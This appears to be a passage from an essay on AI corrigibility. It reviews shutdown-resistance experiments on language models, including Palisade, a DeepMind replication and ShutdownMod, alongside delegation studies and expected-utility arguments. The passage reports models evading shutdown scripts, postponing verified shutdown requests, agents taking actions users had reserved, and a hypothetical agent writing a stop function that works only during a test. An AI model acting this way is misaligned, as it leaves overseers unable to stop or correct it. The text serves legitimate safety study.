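An agent that wants to shut down may still create others that people can't stop. Conitzer warns that it might first launch several powerful AIs to make sure its own shutdown succeeds. It might also help similar agents shut down, if it takes its own choice as evidence that they would do the same for it. Requiring the agent to shut down without help from other AIs might remove the incentive to help similar agents.

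An agent that wants to stop would not necessarily be safer if it also wanted its copies to stop. Goldstein and Robinson report a reviewer's worry that an agent which regards every copy or similar version as itself might try to destroy the world.

On the construction site, an agent with this goal doesn't care what the cranes do after it shuts down. If people let it shut down as soon as the building is finished, it leaves out the stop function to finish sooner. If they insist on seeing the cranes stop first, it writes the function, which it can't remove after shutting down. But if a function that works only during the test is quicker to write, the agent will write that one.

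## 2025 and 2026: what shutdown tests on trained models show

Most of the proposals so far assume that designers can write the agent's utility function. Even Thornley and Hudson, who expect to train their agents, start from an exact description of the preferences they want. Developers make a language model by training a neural network to predict text, then training it further to follow instructions and complete tasks. They never write a utility function, and nobody can point to U_N or U_S among the trained network's parameters.

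People usually try to stop such a model by putting an instruction in its input, alongside the task description. This often works, because training rewarded the model for following instructions. But training also rewarded it for finishing tasks, and nothing guarantees that it values stopping. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people halt machines, calls an instruction "only another consideration the model weighs". Experiments can measure how much weight the model gives it.

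### Palisade's maths problems

In 2025, the AI safety group Palisade Research tested thirteen models on a list of maths problems. As Thorstad describes the study, the models ran a command to fetch each problem. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would start a script that shut the model down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems, which meant it had got round the shutdown.

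The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they had no instruction to allow it. With such an instruction from the user, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the instruction added that it should allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2% when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

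Perez reports more than 100,000 trials in total, with some models resisting shutdown in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction to allow it. Palisade also moved the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and is supposed to outrank the user's message. This made most models more likely to resist, even though a developer who wanted to strengthen a stop instruction would probably have put it there.

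Thorstad gives several reasons not to generalise from these results. They come from one study of one task, in which carrying on did no significant harm. Once the models were told to allow shutdown, most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4, and Thorstad thinks the results for the other twelve could count as evidence against widespread resistance. Newer models have also replaced all three models named here.

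### Confusion about priorities

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a simpler explanation, that the models didn't know which instruction took priority. The researchers built their own version of the test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times per condition. They used a stricter measure than Palisade, counting the model as compliant only if it immediately asked for the next problem and so triggered the shutdown.

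| Condition | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply with any shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown comes before everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The clearer instructions also worked in all 500 runs on o3 and o4-mini. When Gemini failed to comply, it wrote in its reasoning that it had to finish its main task or at least save its progress. In 33% of the noncompliant runs without an advance instruction and 89% of those with one, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

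DeepMind concludes that this test provides little evidence of a drive to survive. It doesn't claim that its wording would work everywhere, and a model that fails about 0.3% of the time could still get through 1,000 runs without a failure.

A Palisade staff member replied in the comments on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a LessWrong post that reprints parts of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They said confusion doesn't fully explain why some models still resisted after very explicit instructions about priority, or why moving the instruction to the system prompt made resistance more common. They also warned against taking a model's stated reasoning at face value. One model had remarked on how simple the problems were, but harder problems made almost no difference to the results.

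DeepMind had tried Palisade's clearer instructions in its own version of the test and found that they worked less well than DeepMind's instructions. So part of the disagreement is about which wording counts as clear.

The last row of the table is good evidence against a desire to survive for its own sake. But it doesn't show whether the models resisted shutdown out of confusion or for the reason Omohundro gave in his chess robot argument. An agent that cared only about submitting its answers would also accept shutdown afterwards, because shutdown could no longer stop it from submitting them.

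A commenter on DeepMind's post similarly argued that the model recognises that avoiding shutdown would help with its task, but gives more weight to a clear instruction. A reply distinguished this from a general tendency to self-preservation acquired in training, and said the experiments could be explained without such a tendency. The commenter answered that the convergence argument has only ever required reasoning from the task at hand.

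The commenter seems right about the argument, and DeepMind seems right about the remedy in this test. The stop instruction behaves somewhat like a safety term whose weight depends on its wording. If the wording is weak, the model often continues the task instead of stopping.

### ShutdownMod

In *ShutdownMod*, published in October 2026, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, tested newer models in more varied settings. They took a recording of an agent at work, cut it off partway through, added a request to shut down and asked a model to respond. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its real operator. Postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task all counted as non-compliance.

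The recordings came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. Combining 50 tasks or sessions from each source with six wordings of the request, ten interruption points and seven models gave 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

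Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests in which the model had no way to check who had sent the request. In a third set, they hid a false shutdown request in a file or database result that the model read during its work, so that stopping was the mistake. The Terminal-Bench results were:

| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without it | Stopped for a false request (out of 32) |
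|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the unsigned requests but obeyed every request it could check, and only one false request fooled it. Some apparent resistance may therefore be reasonable caution about who is giving the order. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed most unsigned requests, but anyone who could slip text into its files could usually stop it.

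Caution doesn't explain all the failures, since 61% of those on SWE-chat came after the model had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine. In about a quarter of the SWE-chat failures, the model's stated reason was that the task came first. Kimi K3 once verified a request and then postponed the shutdown because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it. Another request warned Kimi K3 that its budget was running out, and the model treated the request as a reason to hurry.

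In all three settings, models complied most often when the request said that the team had cancelled the task. A cancelled task leaves the model nothing to finish, so this result, like DeepMind's last condition, fits both explanations.

Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent would get a perfect score if it manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown. They also tested only goals stated in the models' instructions, and a goal acquired in training might produce more resistance.

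ShutdownMod tests requirement 1, and a model that passes could still fail requirement 4 completely. The 2015 agent, if it still had its safety term, would also get a perfect score on ShutdownMod, but it would leave the stop function out of every crane.

### Stop instructions and the agents that models create

Language models now regularly start other agents and give them part of a task, so researchers could test requirement 4 directly. There is no known test of whether a model passes a stop instruction on to the agents it creates. The closest studies are about other kinds of restriction.

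Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MasDrift*, gave groups of agents 600 office tasks in which the user had reserved some actions for later approval. For example, an agent might have to prepare a batch of payments without issuing any. A single agent took a reserved action in at most 1% of tasks. With one layer of supervisors passing work down, the figure was 2.7%, and with three layers it was 19.8%. The share of tasks completed rose by 4.6 percentage points over the same range, so delegation weakened the restriction more than the goal.

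Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* how a restriction can lose its force without disappearing. In one example, a reviewer notes that nobody has approved sending a document outside the company. The missing approval still appears in the handover note, but only as a formality, and the next agent asks to send the document. In one set of tests, agents working from weakened notes chose a forbidden action 85% of the time. None did when the researchers restored the full restriction to the same notes.

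The agent in Theorem 6 leaves out a stop function to save effort. Here the restriction seems to fade as one agent summarises the work for another, so the last agent resembles one that never had a safety term. Repeating the user's original words at each step may prevent this. Xu and colleagues found that checking every action against the original request reduced unauthorised actions in every model they tested. That wouldn't help with a model that had its own reason to drop the restriction.

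Software can also stop helpers without relying on a model to pass anything on. A language model only produces text, and another program turns that text into actions. Perez notes that people can halt this program, for example by cutting its connection, whatever the model writes. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) includes a test that checks that stopping a chat also stops its helpers. This tests the surrounding program and doesn't show what the model would build if it had the choice.

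Such programs can fail too, because an external stop, like Armstrong's wire, works only on what someone has connected to it. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found that the stop command in one coding tool, Claude Code, reported success while the target process kept running. It also found that sub-agents could write files outside their assigned workspace whenever their parent could.

Researchers could test requirement 4 directly by asking a model to write a helper, telling it that people must be able to stop everything it builds, and varying how much extra work a stop function takes. An agent like the one in Theorem 6 would leave the function out even if it took almost no work. A model that gave the instruction some weight would include the function unless it took too much work.

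### Whether expected-utility theory fits these systems

The 2015 theorems concern agents that maximise expected utility, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute regards them as a sign of a more general problem. In the passages reprinted in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, it calls corrigibility "anti-natural" for a capable planner, because solving hard problems means finding ways round technical obstacles, and the same thinking can get round a safeguard. The institute expects training to produce a rough imitation of corrigibility that looks right in tests but fails once the system becomes much more capable.

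One critic in the comments rejects expected-utility theory as the starting point. The theory assumes that an agent's preferences meet conditions set out by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, including completeness, transitivity and independence. The critic says that people, states, companies and language models don't meet these conditions well, partly because thinking uses up resources. An agent that met them perfectly might need more computation than its universe could provide. People also change what they want in response to evidence, whereas under the theory evidence changes only their beliefs.

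A defender replied that the theory is the best available and underlies game theory and much of economics. The defender compared discarding its conclusions because it has gaps to discarding Newton's predictions because his theory of gravity isn't final. Another commenter answered that physicists know where Newton's theory stops working, but nobody has a comparable rule for when an intelligent system will behave like a maximiser. This answer is strong because an approximate theory is useful only if people know roughly how far to trust it.

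Several proposals avoid the theorems by violating one of their conditions. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that human oversight lowers the expected success of almost any settled goal. The argument assumes that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that they satisfy independence. Clark accepts that it does not apply to an agent with incomplete preferences, like Thornley's. It also does not apply to an agent that ranks obedience above any amount of work, because such a ranking violates continuity.

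But not every negative result assumes all of expected utility theory. Audere's proof about bets, for example, assumes only that the agent's preferences aren't circular, so an agent that isn't an expected-utility maximiser can still face the conflict it describes.

Researchers have also tested directly whether language models have anything like a utility function. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, and found that a utility function predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether a model's preferences affect how well it works. They fitted a ranking of outcomes for each of seven models, and these rankings correctly predicted about 94% of further choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant summaries, incident reports and translations.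 If its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51% of the time, no better than chance. When the prompt simply urged the model to do well, they preferred the result 77% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a consistent ranking doesn't show that a model will work towards what it ranks highly. The sponsor was fictional and the tasks were short, so the result may not carry over to an agent pursuing a long project. But the theorems assume a utility function that guides action, so a ranking that appears only in a questionnaire isn't enough for them to apply.

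The shutdown tests give the critics some support for present models. Moving an instruction from the user's message to the system prompt changed how often models resisted shutdown, even though it doesn't change what a model stands to gain or lose. This is hard to explain with one fixed utility function over outcomes, though a defender could say the move changed what the model believed its operators wanted.

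The tests can't refute the claim about more capable planners, because the institute could attribute today's compliance to weak planning. One commenter complained that the institute's supporters count every case of resistance as a success for the theory and excuse every counterexample. Another replied that models recognise artificial tests, so their good behaviour in them shows little. ShutdownMod partly addresses this objection. Two other language models, acting as judges, rated its SWE-chat tests and genuine conversations about equally likely to be evaluations, and non-compliance in those tests was still only 1.4%. But the judges' ratings don't show what the tested models recognised.

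Harms, who proposed corrigibility as an agent's only goal, thinks people would have to test whether training moves an almost corrigible agent towards full corrigibility or away from it. Repeating the same shutdown tests on successive models would help. If resistance to shutdown came to depend less on wording and more on how much unfinished work was at stake, that would suggest the models were becoming more like the agents in the theorems.
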